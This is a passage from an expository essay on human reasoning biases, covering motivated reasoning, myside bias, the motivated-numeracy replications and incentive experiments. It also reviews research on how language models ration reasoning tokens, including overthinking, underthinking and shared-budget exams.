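Stanovich and West also doubt that automatic responses fit modern life as well as Gigerenzer suggests. Insurance, medical screening and technical work often require people to set aside context and follow an abstract rule, as laboratory problems do. Anyone who knows that people rely on a mental shortcut can also exploit it. Choosing a product you recognise is sensible if good products become well known, but advertisers can pay to make any product well known. News reports make rare disasters easy to remember, so people who judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind will overestimate the risk of such disasters.

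The two sides recommend different remedies. Gigerenzer would redesign the information, for instance by printing natural frequencies on screening leaflets. Stanovich and West agree that this helps, but point out that information won't always come in a convenient form, so people also need to learn when to distrust their first response.

### What each theory predicts for AI

If people reason well about cheats and frequencies because of mechanisms that evolved as their ancestors traded favours and counted animals, a language model should have these strengths only to the extent that it learned them from human writing. Researchers could test this with invented rules in unfamiliar settings, comparing how a model reasons about a rule that someone might cheat on and a permission rule that nobody gains by breaking. Natural frequencies should help a model only by making the problem clearer or the calculation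 shorter. If they still help when the frequency and probability versions are equally clear and need the same number of steps, the likely cause is how such problems were written in the model's training text.

Ecological rationality applies more directly to AI, because the error of any system that learns from samples can be divided into bias, variance and noise. A model's training data take the place of the environment in which a person learns, so we should expect its quick answers to be good on problems like those it trained on and worse on rare forms of the same task. Where it has a lot of training data, it has less to gain from ignoring information, just as the visitor with many temperature readings should use them. A model's size is a poor guide to how much it would gain, since large neural networks often predict well even when they are flexible enough to fit their training data exactly.

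AI also has a rough parallel to the conflict between what spreads a person's genes and what the person wants. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, which may not be what the user wants. But developers can change the reward, which no one can do with past natural selection.

Some of a model's apparent biases may also come from how it reads the question. Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to a new version of the Linda problem would test this, as it did with people. Stanovich and West's argument is harder to apply, because if stronger models give the textbook answer more often, they may understand the problem better or may just have been trained on more textbook answers.

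## The view that people reason towards what suits them

Many errors lean towards a conclusion that the person would like to be true. Psychologists call the process behind such errors motivated reasoning. By contrast, saving effort, not knowing a rule or using a method in the wrong setting causes errors whatever the person wants to find. For example, people who say that the ball costs 10 cents were not hoping for that answer. Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with myside bias, which is the pattern of judging or producing evidence in favour of what one already thinks. Motivated reasoning is one of several explanations of that pattern.

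### How a wish affects reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account. People want to see themselves as objective, so they try to justify the conclusion they want with a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But what they want to believe affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind. They don't notice this, so the conclusion feels like an honest judgment.

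Kunda describes two experiments in which researchers led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. In one experiment, the first group recalled more introverted memories than the second. In the other, the first group recalled such memories faster. The facts still limited how people saw themselves, since in similar experiments extraverts still described themselves as more extraverted than introverts did.

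Wanting a particular conclusion can also lead people to use a rule they would otherwise ignore. Suppose a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people learn both how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are (the base rate). They typically ignore the base rate. But when researchers asked people to answer as the lawyer for the company that owned the green cars, people did use it, and judged it much less likely that the car was green when green cars were rare. They must already have known how to use the base rate. Kunda adds that playing a lawyer may have made people think harder, rather than search for a helpful rule.

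People also check unwelcome evidence more strictly. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters crime. Each side found more fault with the study it disliked, pointing to small samples or missing controls, and the two sides ended up further apart. However, the researchers had supplied a list of criticisms, and before people saw it, a single study moved both sides towards its conclusion. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they can't find anything wrong with it.

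Finally, a wish can affect when people stop looking for evidence. Kruglanski, in work that Kunda discusses, says the search "freezes" once people reach a conclusion they like. If they dislike the conclusion, they keep looking. Kunda agrees that this happens, but thinks that wishes also affect what people consider.

Intelligent people can reason this way too. If people can believe only what they can justify, someone who knows more and argues better can justify more. Kunda suspected that a stronger desire to be accurate could increase the bias of someone who also wants a particular answer, because they would think more and find more justifications for it. Nobody had properly tested this when she wrote.

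### What people have at stake

One thing people have at stake is their view of themselves as healthy, competent and decent. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor.

People also have a stake in their standing in a group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, see this as the main reason Americans disagree along party lines about scientific facts. One voter's opinion about global warming has almost no effect on the climate, but a voter whose opinion offends their friends can lose trust and even work. Believing what the group believes may therefore serve each person's interests, although everyone is worse off when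 the whole country does it. Kahan and his colleagues stress that few facts become signs of group loyalty. For example, Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose a third stake, winning arguments, because they think people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them.

### The dangerous-car experiment

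In Scientific American, Stanovich describes how he and West tested myside bias with a question about road safety. They told one group of Americans that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban its sale. A second group read the same claim about the Ford Explorer, the American car that the figure actually came from, and read that Germany was considering a ban.

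| | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

People above the median for intelligence in the sample were just as biased as people below it.

The experiment is less clear than it looks, because people could answer differently in the two cases without misjudging the evidence. An American might hesitate to tell Germany what to do, or might care more about a danger on roads they use. Asking a third group whether Germany should ban a dangerous Swedish car would help to separate these reasons from loyalty to an American product. But neither reason explains why more intelligent people made no more effort to treat the two cases alike.

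Other studies also found no relationship between this bias and intelligence. Stanovich and West looked at 15 questions on which people's answers favoured their own habits or allegiances. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. Stanovich and West divided their sample of university students into a more able and a less able group. The bias was no smaller in the more able group on any of the 15 questions.

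The same is true when people produce arguments instead of giving opinions. In research by Perkins, more intelligent people thought of more arguments on an issue, but their advantage was much smaller for arguments against their own position. Paul Klaczynski asked people to criticise flawed experiments. People with better verbal ability gave better criticisms of all the experiments, but they were harsher on experiments with unwelcome results to the same degree as everyone else. Correlations between ability and bias are weaker in samples of students, but it is still surprising that several of them were zero.

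### Instructions to set beliefs aside

Belief bias in formal arguments seems to contradict these results, since more able people are less prone to it. The instructions probably explain the difference. In one such task, the instructions tell people to suppose that the premises are true, even if they seem false. People then read that everything that is smoked is good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and have to say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health, which it does.

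Telling people to set aside their own opinions turns the problem into a test of decoupling, which more able people are better at. A typical myside task, in which people grade other students' reasoning about abortion, doesn't include that instruction. More able people could probably set their opinions aside, but they have no more reason than anyone else to try. The correlation with intelligence therefore returns when the researcher gives everyone this goal, because people then differ only in their ability to achieve it.

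### Motivated numeracy

Kahan and his colleagues argued that ability can make partisan reasoning worse. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. For some the study tested a skin cream, and for others it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. People had to compare proportions, because the obvious comparisons between raw numbers gave the wrong answer, as in the medical trial in which 200 of 275 treated patients improved. The researchers could swap the column headings to make the same numbers show that the ban had reduced crime or that it had increased it.

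Overall, 59 per cent of participants got the answer wrong. When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. When the data were about a gun ban, people did better if the right answer suited their politics. In the statistical model, this advantage was 25 percentage points for people who had scored three out of nine on a numeracy test and 45 points for people who had scored seven. The more numerate were therefore more polarized. But the 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points, so the real difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

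In Kahan's explanation, everyone starts with the quick reading of the table, which is wrong. Numerate people who like that answer don't make the effort to check it, so they are as wrong as anyone else. Those who dislike it work out the proportions and discover the mistake, which less numerate people often can't do. So numeracy helps mainly when the correct answer is welcome. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical analysis, argues that this mechanism involves no motivated reasoning, because the motive affects only whether people do the calculation, and those who do it do it properly.

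### Later tests

The result became famous but has not held up well. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported failing to find the effect while testing a way to reduce bias. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) examines whether their study was a convincing replication.

Persson, Andersson and colleagues published their hypotheses and planned analysis before repeating the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). They did not confirm that numerate people were more biased. However, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues report in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025) that people again found the political version harder than the neutral one.

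The best test is in Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). Kahan and Ellen Peters had argued that a replication needs a large sample of typical Americans, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel. They first checked with one of the original authors that the panel was suitable. Each person saw Kahan's numbers presented as the results of a study on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

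People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and numeracy helped just as much when the right answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, the more numerate half were less biased, with a bias of about 2 points compared with 19 for the less numerate half, though this difference could be chance.

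A few studies are more favourable to Kahan, including an Australian one about climate change that found the effect. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found partisan judgments but could not settle whether numeracy changed them. The basic bias itself does not appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues tested 1,114 Democrats and Republicans with questions about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, and found no partisan difference.

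On balance, people interpret evidence as favouring their own side, at least on some topics, but numeracy probably doesn't make this bias worse. This agrees with Stanovich and West's finding that cognitive ability makes little difference to myside bias.

Some of the bias may also come from difficulty rather than motive. Gustafsson and colleagues gave people in Britain a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. If people had been determined to deny the unwelcome result, seeing it more clearly should not have helped so much. Many had probably relied on what they already believed instead of doing a calculation they found too hard.

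### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raise a more basic objection. People on different sides of an issue usually start with different beliefs about the facts, and a surprising result deserves more suspicion than an expected one. If more sophisticated people rely more on their prior beliefs, they could become more polarized without caring which side wins.

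Suppose that one study in five is badly flawed. Sound studies report the truth, and flawed ones are equally likely to report either result. A new study reports that gun bans increase crime. Before reading it, one reader was 90 per cent sure that bans reduce crime, and another was 90 per cent sure that they increase it. How likely should each think it is that the study is flawed?

chance that the study is flawed = .2 × .5 ÷ (.2 × .5 + .8 × prior belief in the reported result)

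The first reader has a prior belief of .1 and calculates a 56 per cent chance that the study is flawed. The second has a prior belief of .9 and calculates a 12 per cent chance. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same study, so the first reader is right to think that it is probably flawed.

The first reader should still become less confident that bans reduce crime, dropping from 90 per cent to 50. If a second study of the same quality then reports the opposite result, both readers should return to where they started. In the death-penalty experiment, people moved further apart instead. That can be reasonable under more complicated assumptions, for instance if the two sides already disagree about which research methods work, but unequal scrutiny alone doesn't justify it.

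The objection is also weaker for Kahan's task, because people had to say what a table showed, not whether gun bans work. Beliefs about guns don't indicate which of two proportions is larger. Stagnaro and colleagues measured people's beliefs about each topic separately from their politics. People were 6 points more accurate when the right answer matched their prior beliefs, and accounting for those beliefs reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1.

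Kunda concedes that this objection, which critics had made since the 1970s, could explain many of the studies she reviews, including the one on the death penalty. The best reply comes from experiments that assign the motive at random. In one of these, people watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a quiz and others expected him to be their opponent. Those who expected a partner rated his ability higher and put less of his success down to luck. On average the two groups must have started with the same beliefs, so only what they wanted can explain the difference. Even those who expected an opponent rated him above average, which fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows.

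### Stanovich's later view

In 2009, Stanovich described myside bias as another habit of the cognitive miser, but by the time of *The Bias That Divides Us* (2021) he saw it as an outlier among biases. Intelligence does not predict it, and neither do thinking dispositions such as open-mindedness, which predict many other biases. Someone who is very biased about one issue may be fair about another. Stanovich concludes that the bias depends less on the person than on the belief, especially how strongly the person holds it.

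He also accepts much of the objection from prior beliefs. He thinks it is reasonable to judge new evidence by an old belief if that belief rests on evidence. The mistake is to judge evidence on a factual question by a conviction, by which he means a belief that comes from a person's values or allegiances. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because most political beliefs rest partly on evidence and partly on values or allegiances, and people tend to think their own convictions rest on evidence.

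### The condition this cause needs

Motivated reasoning requires that a person stand to gain or lose by believing the conclusion, whether in self-regard, in standing or in an argument. A strong prior belief is not enough, because it can lead someone to scrutinise evidence unevenly even when they would be equally happy with either answer. To show that a motive caused an error, researchers have to change the stake while keeping the evidence and prior beliefs the same, as in the quiz experiment. An AI system does not risk losing friends over its conclusions, so it would meet the condition for motivated reasoning only if something else, such as the rewards in its training, favoured some conclusions regardless of whether they were true.

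## Whether effort or knowledge removes errors in people

If people make errors because they are saving effort, they should do better when someone slows them down or pays them to be right. If they make errors because they don't know a rule, extra thinking should help little until they learn it. Psychologists have tried both encouraging effort and teaching rules, mostly on probability problems, where people have no preferred conclusion to defend.

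### Slowing down and knowing the rule

People usually reason better in experiments that ask them to think slowly than in experiments that rush them. Rushing may make people reason worse than usual, so this difference doesn't prove that slowing down helps. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) therefore added a control group who worked at their own pace.

The participants were 1,706 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first session, they took tests of reflection and numeracy and answered 12 easy questions about six rules. At least a day later, they tried 12 harder problems, two for each of six biases. The biases were the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect, denominator neglect, probability matching, default bias (favouring whatever happens if one does nothing) and a tendency to judge a treatment mainly by how many treated patients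 improved.

The easy questions had no tempting wrong answer. In one, Sally owns a car, and people rank how likely the car is to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, and to be green with Bluetooth speakers. The combination has to come last, just as "feminist bank teller" has to come below "bank teller" for Linda. But nothing about Sally makes the combination tempting, so anyone who puts it last has at least some grasp of the rule.

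Before the harder problems, the researchers gave each group different instructions:

| Instructions | Typical time per problem | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Give your best answer (control) | 33 seconds | 7.07 |
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 25 seconds | 6.26 |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 41 seconds | 7.39 |
| Earn $0.50 if a randomly chosen answer is right | 35 seconds | 7.27 |

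Rushing harmed people's reasoning more than reflecting improved it. The small gain from reflection is itself doubtful, because the group that reflected happened to know slightly more of the rules. After the researchers adjusted for this, that group's advantage over the control group was no longer statistically significant. The same adjustment made the effect of payment significant, but the effect was still small.

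Knowing the right rule mattered much more than effort. In the control group, people who had missed both easy questions about a rule solved 26.5 per cent of the harder problems that needed it, while those who had got both right solved 68.5 per cent. Knowing the rule can't account for all of this difference, since people who know one rule tend to know others and to be better with numbers.

To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a statistical model that included reflection, numeracy, education and knowledge of the other rules. In a model of this kind, each factor multiplies the odds of a correct answer:

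new odds = old odds × e^(coefficient)

The coefficient for the specific rule was .577 for each easy question answered correctly. Getting both right therefore multiplies the odds by e^1.154, or about 3.2. For someone who would otherwise have an even chance of solving a problem, the model's coefficients imply these changes:

| Change | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Having to answer at once | 41% |
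| Instructions to reflect | 52% |
| Payment for a right answer | 54% |
| Highest instead of lowest score on the Cognitive Reflection Test | 59% |
| Both rule questions right instead of neither | 76% |

People weren't randomly assigned to know the rules, so those who get both Sally and Linda right may just be more careful. But carefulness should help equally with the questions about every rule. When the model included both the matching rule and one picked at random from the other five, the matching rule's coefficient stayed at about .58, while the random rule's averaged about .17 over 500 draws. Most of the effect therefore seems specific to the matching rule.

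More reflective people also gained more from knowing a rule. Stanovich's account predicts this, because it holds that people need both a rule and the inclination to use it. But the short instructions to reflect helped people who knew the rule no more than people who didn't, so such instructions don't reproduce whatever reflective people do with a rule.

The request may have been too weak, since people spent only about eight seconds longer on each problem. Lawson and colleagues found similar results when they left out people who seemed not to have followed the instructions, but a better test would give people a much stronger reason to try.

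### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), offered some people a bonus of more than a month's income. They ran the experiment in Nairobi, where they could afford to do this for hundreds of people. The 1,236 participants, all university students, first answered two questions about one bias without a bonus. They then answered two about another bias, and could earn a bonus on one of these, picked at random. For some students the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), which is normal for a laboratory experiment. For the rest it was 13,000 shillings, more than the typical student's monthly income of 12,000.

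The experiment covered base-rate neglect and the four-card task, each in an abstract and a more intuitive version. It also included an anchoring task and two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the anchoring task, the last digit of a student's phone number determined whether they saw a number near 20 or one near 80. They then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

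The normal bonus didn't change how long students spent on the questions, but the large one increased it by about 40 per cent. Despite the extra time, students did not do detectably better than with the normal bonus on five of the six tasks. The researchers could rule out gains larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, so a modest effect remains possible on some tasks. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong. A panel of 68 people, mostly researchers in experimental economics, had predicted that performance would improve by a quarter with the normal bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

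The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, where Lawson and colleagues report that correct answers rose from around 35 per cent to 48. Their explanation is that most people already have the skills for at least one of the questions, since the bat-and-ball problem needs only addition and subtraction. They suspect that many people did not know the rule needed for the other tasks, so offering them money could not help.

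Even on this test, the large bonus removed only about a fifth of the errors (13 of 65 percentage points). In Meyer's study, telling people which of their answers were wrong removed a little under a quarter. So even on the problems that best fit the idea that people err to save effort, most errors remain after people are offered a large bonus or told which answers are wrong.

The evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes an experiment by Lieder and colleagues, who treat anchoring as a way to save effort. In their model, people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate step by step, stopping sooner when delay is penalized more and errors less. The experiment found this pattern, and incentives reduced the bias. The results may differ because adjusting helps only people who know roughly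 where the answer lies, and few people, including students in Nairobi, know how long sunlight takes to reach Jupiter.

### First answers and second thoughts

Another way to measure the benefit of thinking is to have each person answer twice, first immediately and then after reflection. Lawson and colleagues gave a fifth group these instructions, and its accuracy rose from 50.7 per cent on the first answers to 59.1 per cent on the second. The control group, who answered only once and at their own pace, scored 58.9 per cent, so reflection only brought people back to their normal level.

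The method also shows whether people who end up right had to correct themselves, which depends on the problem. When Lawson and colleagues tried the bat-and-ball problem on a separate group of 88 people, only 8 were right on their first attempt, and 28 were right on their second. At least 20 of those 28 must therefore have started with a wrong answer and then corrected it, which is the pattern expected from override.

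The results are different for problems about base rates. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) told people that a study contained 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and that one participant, picked at random, was brave. People had three seconds to say whether he was more likely to be a businessman or a fireman, while also remembering a pattern of crosses, and could then reconsider for as long as they liked. Most people who solved such problems throughout the experiment without help were right from their first answer.

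People can even give worse answers after thinking for longer. On problems like Linda's, people in the same research avoided the conjunction fallacy in about 16 per cent of their first answers, but in only 5 to 10 per cent of their second, when they had as much time as they wanted. Some of the early successes were probably hurried guesses, since two of the four options counted as correct, but most people still chose a wrong answer when they had unlimited time.

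Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), asked whether more able people's advantage comes before or after deliberation. They gave 224 students descriptions that fitted a stereotype, along with base rates that often favoured a different answer. For each problem, they told the students to judge either by the statistics or by their beliefs about such people. If the stereotype always comes to mind first, it should interfere with judging by the statistics more than the statistics interfere with judging by belief, just as reading a word interferes with naming the colour of its ink.

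The least able students had trouble setting the stereotype aside when they had to answer from the statistics. For the most able, the statistics interfered with using the stereotype, so they did worse when they had to answer from belief. The pattern was the same for students who had only about five seconds to respond. An earlier study by Thompson and Johnson collected two answers to each problem and also found that intelligence predicted accuracy on both the first and the second.

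Some of the advantage of abler people therefore appears before they have had much chance to make an effort. They may have practised using statistics until it became automatic, or they may calculate quickly. Thompson and colleagues can't separate intelligence from thinking habits either, because their measure of ability combined an intelligence test with tests of numeracy, reflection and open-mindedness. They also used simple problems, with numbers as lopsided as 997 in 1,000, and don't expect even able people to compare two awkward ratios at a glance.

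### Five minutes of training

Since knowing a rule predicts success, teaching it should help. Boissin and colleagues gave about half of their participants a short explanation after each of three practice problems. In the problem about the brave man, the explanation was that firemen may be braver on average, but some businessmen are brave too, and this group contained about 200 times as many businessmen. The training took less than five minutes. The control group did the same practice problems without the explanations.

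The trained group's considered answers to base-rate problems improved by 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for the control group. In a separate experiment on conjunction problems, the trained group improved by 58 points and the control group by 4. First answers improved too, so most people who benefited no longer had to correct themselves.

Two months later, the researchers retested those trained participants who were willing to return, 34 for base rates and 41 for conjunctions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from these people:

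| Problems and answers | Before training | Just after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, first answer | 28 | 77 | 59 |
| Base rates, considered answer | 53 | 87 | 81 |
| Conjunctions, first answer | 14 | 63 | 43 |
| Conjunctions, considered answer | 5 | 63 | 34 |

The effect of training on base rates lasted well, but almost half of the gain in the answers people gave after deliberating about conjunctions had disappeared by the retest. The retest had no control group, so practice may explain a little of the remaining improvement.

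People had learned something specific, and the benefit did not spread to other problems. Those trained on base rates got no better at conjunction problems, or at a question about what place you are in after you pass the car in fifth place. The answer is fifth, but people tend to say fourth. If the training had made people more careful, it should have helped with these problems too. People also hadn't simply learned to reject the obvious answer, since they still did well on problems where it was right.

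It is less clear what they had learned. The researchers doubt that anyone can learn the principles of probability from scratch in five minutes, and conclude that people already had the knowledge and needed someone to stress it. In Stanovich's terms, the training would then have improved detection more than it filled a gap in knowledge. Some people may instead have learned a narrow trick, such as choosing the larger group. That would solve the problem about the fireman, but it wouldn't help a doctor work out that a positive test means a 2 per cent chance of illness.

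### The size of each share

These experiments suggest that extra effort removes roughly between none and a fifth of the errors on problems like these. Lawson's control group got 41 per cent of the problems wrong. Instructions to reflect removed at most about 7 per cent of those errors, and the small payment about 4 per cent. The month's income in Nairobi removed about a fifth of errors on the reflection test and no detectable share on the other tasks.

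If everyone in the control group had done as well as the people who answered both rule questions correctly, the group would have made about 23 per cent fewer errors. That is a generous estimate of the effect of just knowing a rule, because it includes the effects of every other advantage those people had. Trained people, by contrast, made less than half as many errors as the control group on both kinds of problem when tested just after training.

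The difference between 23 per cent and more than half suggests that many people know a rule but don't see that it applies. They can rank the facts about Sally's car and still get the Linda problem wrong. If knowing when to use a rule is part of knowing it, lack of knowledge accounts for at least half of the errors on these problems, and lack of effort for a fifth or less. These shares overlap because reflective people benefit more from the rules they know.

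These are shares of errors, not quite shares of the gap between intelligence and rationality. Neither Lawson's experiment nor Enke's used a full intelligence test. Intelligent people also tend to know more of these rules, so intelligence probably already predicts some of the performance that knowledge explains.

Effort may matter more outside the laboratory. People in an experiment know that someone is testing them, and Lawson's control group spent about half a minute on each problem without encouragement. People scrolling through social media spend far less time on each post, and Lawson and colleagues cite research in which a simple prompt to slow down helped them recognise false news.

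The experiments also used problems on which knowledge is especially likely to help. Lawson and colleagues left out most framing problems because these have no single correct answer, and so no rule that leads to one. Participants had no reason to care about the answers, such as whether Sally's car was green. When people dislike the conclusion a rule leads to, they may not apply the rule even if they know it well and have plenty of time.

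## Whether AI systems ration their computation well

A cognitive miser avoids thinking because it is tiring or takes time from something else. An AI system may have no aversion to effort, but it can still be under pressure to save computation, and it can allocate that computation poorly. Researchers have recently begun to test how well models allocate computation by giving a model several problems and a single token budget for all of them.

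### What thinking costs

Thinking tires people, fills their small working memory and takes time. A language model does not tire, and it can refer back to its earlier reasoning until the text exceeds the length it can process. Users and providers bear the expense and delay of its reasoning, which affect how much the model reasons only if someone intervenes, for example by penalising long answers in training, choosing a low effort setting or cutting the model off after a fixed number of tokens.

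When a model thinks about one task, it gives up the chance to work on others only if they draw on the same allowance. This happens in practice. In a given week, more than 10 per cent of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, manage at least three AI agents at once.

People can also reduce the effort a calculation takes by practising it until it becomes automatic. A model cannot do this while in use, because reasoning does not change the strength of its connections. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a model's reasoning took more computation when it had more letters to count, and the model had to repeat that computation on every trial. Only further training could make the counting automatic.

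### Too much thought and too little

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning without becoming more accurate, and underthinks when it stops too soon. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured overthinking in six open models by sampling answers at successive points in their reasoning. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after the point where accuracy was highest. This figure probably overstates the waste, since the best stopping point is clear only in hindsight and some of the accuracy peaks will be due to chance.

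Underthinking can occur even in a long piece of reasoning. *SteadyThought* (2026) attributes it mainly to models repeatedly switching approach before they have developed a promising one. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both overthinking and underthinking in the same AI agent, and which was more common differed between a set of maths problems and a set of general assistant tasks.

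Reinforcement learning can cause both faults. In one common method, a model writes several answers to each problem, and training strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a correct solution of 200 tokens earns as much as one of 20,000, so the model has no incentive to be brief on easy problems. The usual formula also goes easy on long wrong answers, as Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet explain in *Learning When to Think* (2026). In simplified form, it is:

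correction per token = (reward − group average) ÷ number of tokens in the answer

Training therefore penalizes each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens.

Developers can limit or penalise length, but this can cause underthinking. If training cuts off every attempt at the same point, a solution that needs more tokens gets no reward. Or suppose the reward for a correct solution starts at 1 and each token multiplies it by 0.9999. A 1,000-token solution to an easy problem then gets 0.90, and a 10,000-token solution to a harder problem gets 0.37, even if the harder problem has no shorter solution.

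Giving harder problems more tokens isn't always right either. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took 64 answers to each of a large set of maths questions from three sizes of Qwen3, an open model. Length made little difference on questions that a model nearly always solved or nearly always failed, so extra tokens are wasted on problems beyond the model as well as on easy ones. Length did matter on questions that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, where accuracy was highest at a moderate length.

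He and colleagues also trained models with a simple reward for short answers. One model's answers got shorter at first, then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer.

### Changing strategy as problems grow

The evidence that models manage effort sensibly comes from *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026). The models solve problems that resemble working out which two of several switches control a lamp, using a list of trials that shows which switches were on and whether the lamp lit.

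One strategy is to test each pair of switches against the whole list of trials. Another is to go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs each one rules out. Testing pairs is easier to keep track of, but the number of pairs rises from 3 with 3 switches to 120 with 16. All four models, two from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family, mostly tested pairs on small problems and shifted towards elimination as the problems grew. Their training had not explicitly rewarded them for saving computation.

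They used elimination less when the lamp lit only if exactly one of its two switches was on. Hu and colleagues think this was sensible because elimination works less well under that rule. Suppose that 8 of 16 switches are on and the lamp lights. If the lamp needs both switches on, only 28 of the 120 possible pairs remain. If it needs exactly one on, 64 remain. But when a lamp that needs both stays dark, 92 pairs remain, so elimination saves much work only if the solver starts with the trials in which the lamp lit.

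Problem size only weakly predicted which strategy a model chose. The researchers relied on another language model to classify the strategies, and it matched human labels on 86 per cent of a sample. They acknowledge that models may reason for longer because they have trouble keeping track of intermediate results, not because they are allocating resources. A bigger limitation is that each model worked on one problem at a time, with nothing else to use its tokens on. It may have learned which method works on large problems without considering how much computation the method takes.

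### Exams with a shared budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested five small open models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 on maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model could see all the questions and their point values, and could skip questions or answer them in any order. It had one allowance of reasoning tokens for the whole exam, so it had to choose which questions to use them on.

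A good strategy is to start with the questions that earn the most points per token. A question worth 12 points that takes 4,000 tokens earns 3 points per thousand tokens, while one worth 5 points that takes 500 tokens earns 10, so the second should come first.

Instead, the models mostly worked through the exam in order. The table shows how the number of tokens they spent on each question correlated with its position, difficulty and point value. A negative correlation with position means they spent fewer tokens on later questions.

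| Questions in the exam | Position | Difficulty | Point value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −.17 | .33 | .00 |
| 10 | −.38 | .26 | .04 |
| 20 | −.48 | .11 | .11 |

The figures for position and difficulty each control for the other. As the exams got longer, position mattered more and difficulty mattered less, while point value hardly mattered at any length. In the 20-question exams, the five open models did substantial work on only about eight questions on average. In one set of 10-question exams, models spent about a third of all reasoning tokens on questions that the same model got wrong even when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

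Answering questions in order does little harm if the easiest and most valuable ones come first. When Fan and colleagues put the hardest and least valuable questions first, the DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to start at the top, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points.

Nobody knows exactly how long a question will take before trying it, which partly excuses the models, but they also ignored the point values, which they were given. When the researchers gave each model the 20 questions one at a time, with a twentieth of the budget for each, all seven models did better than they had with the shared budget, by 5 points on average. Some of that gain may have come from removing the distraction of the other questions. In the five-question exams, however, sharing the budget worked slightly better than splitting it equally.

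Telling the models to plan their allocation helped the open models cover more of the 20-question exams, raising the share of questions on which they did substantial work from 40 to 54 per cent. But they spread their effort more evenly without directing it to the questions worth more points, and the correlation between effort and point value fell from .16 to .08.

### What models lose by allocating badly

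*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and compared the results with what the same models could do on separate problems. The researchers first measured how much computation each model used on a contest without a limit, and then allowed it either 20 or 80 per cent of that amount. In some contests the model wrote a single response within a token limit. In others it could run programs, with a limit on the number of actions and a running count of those left.

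To estimate the best possible allocation, the researchers ran every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. A computer then went through all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of these levels or nothing. It chose the affordable combination with the most expected correct answers, which the researchers call the oracle. They measured each model's loss as:

share lost = (oracle's score − contest score) ÷ oracle's score

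With the tight budget and no tools, for example, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 0.72 maths problems per contest, 44 per cent fewer than the 1.28 its oracle solved.

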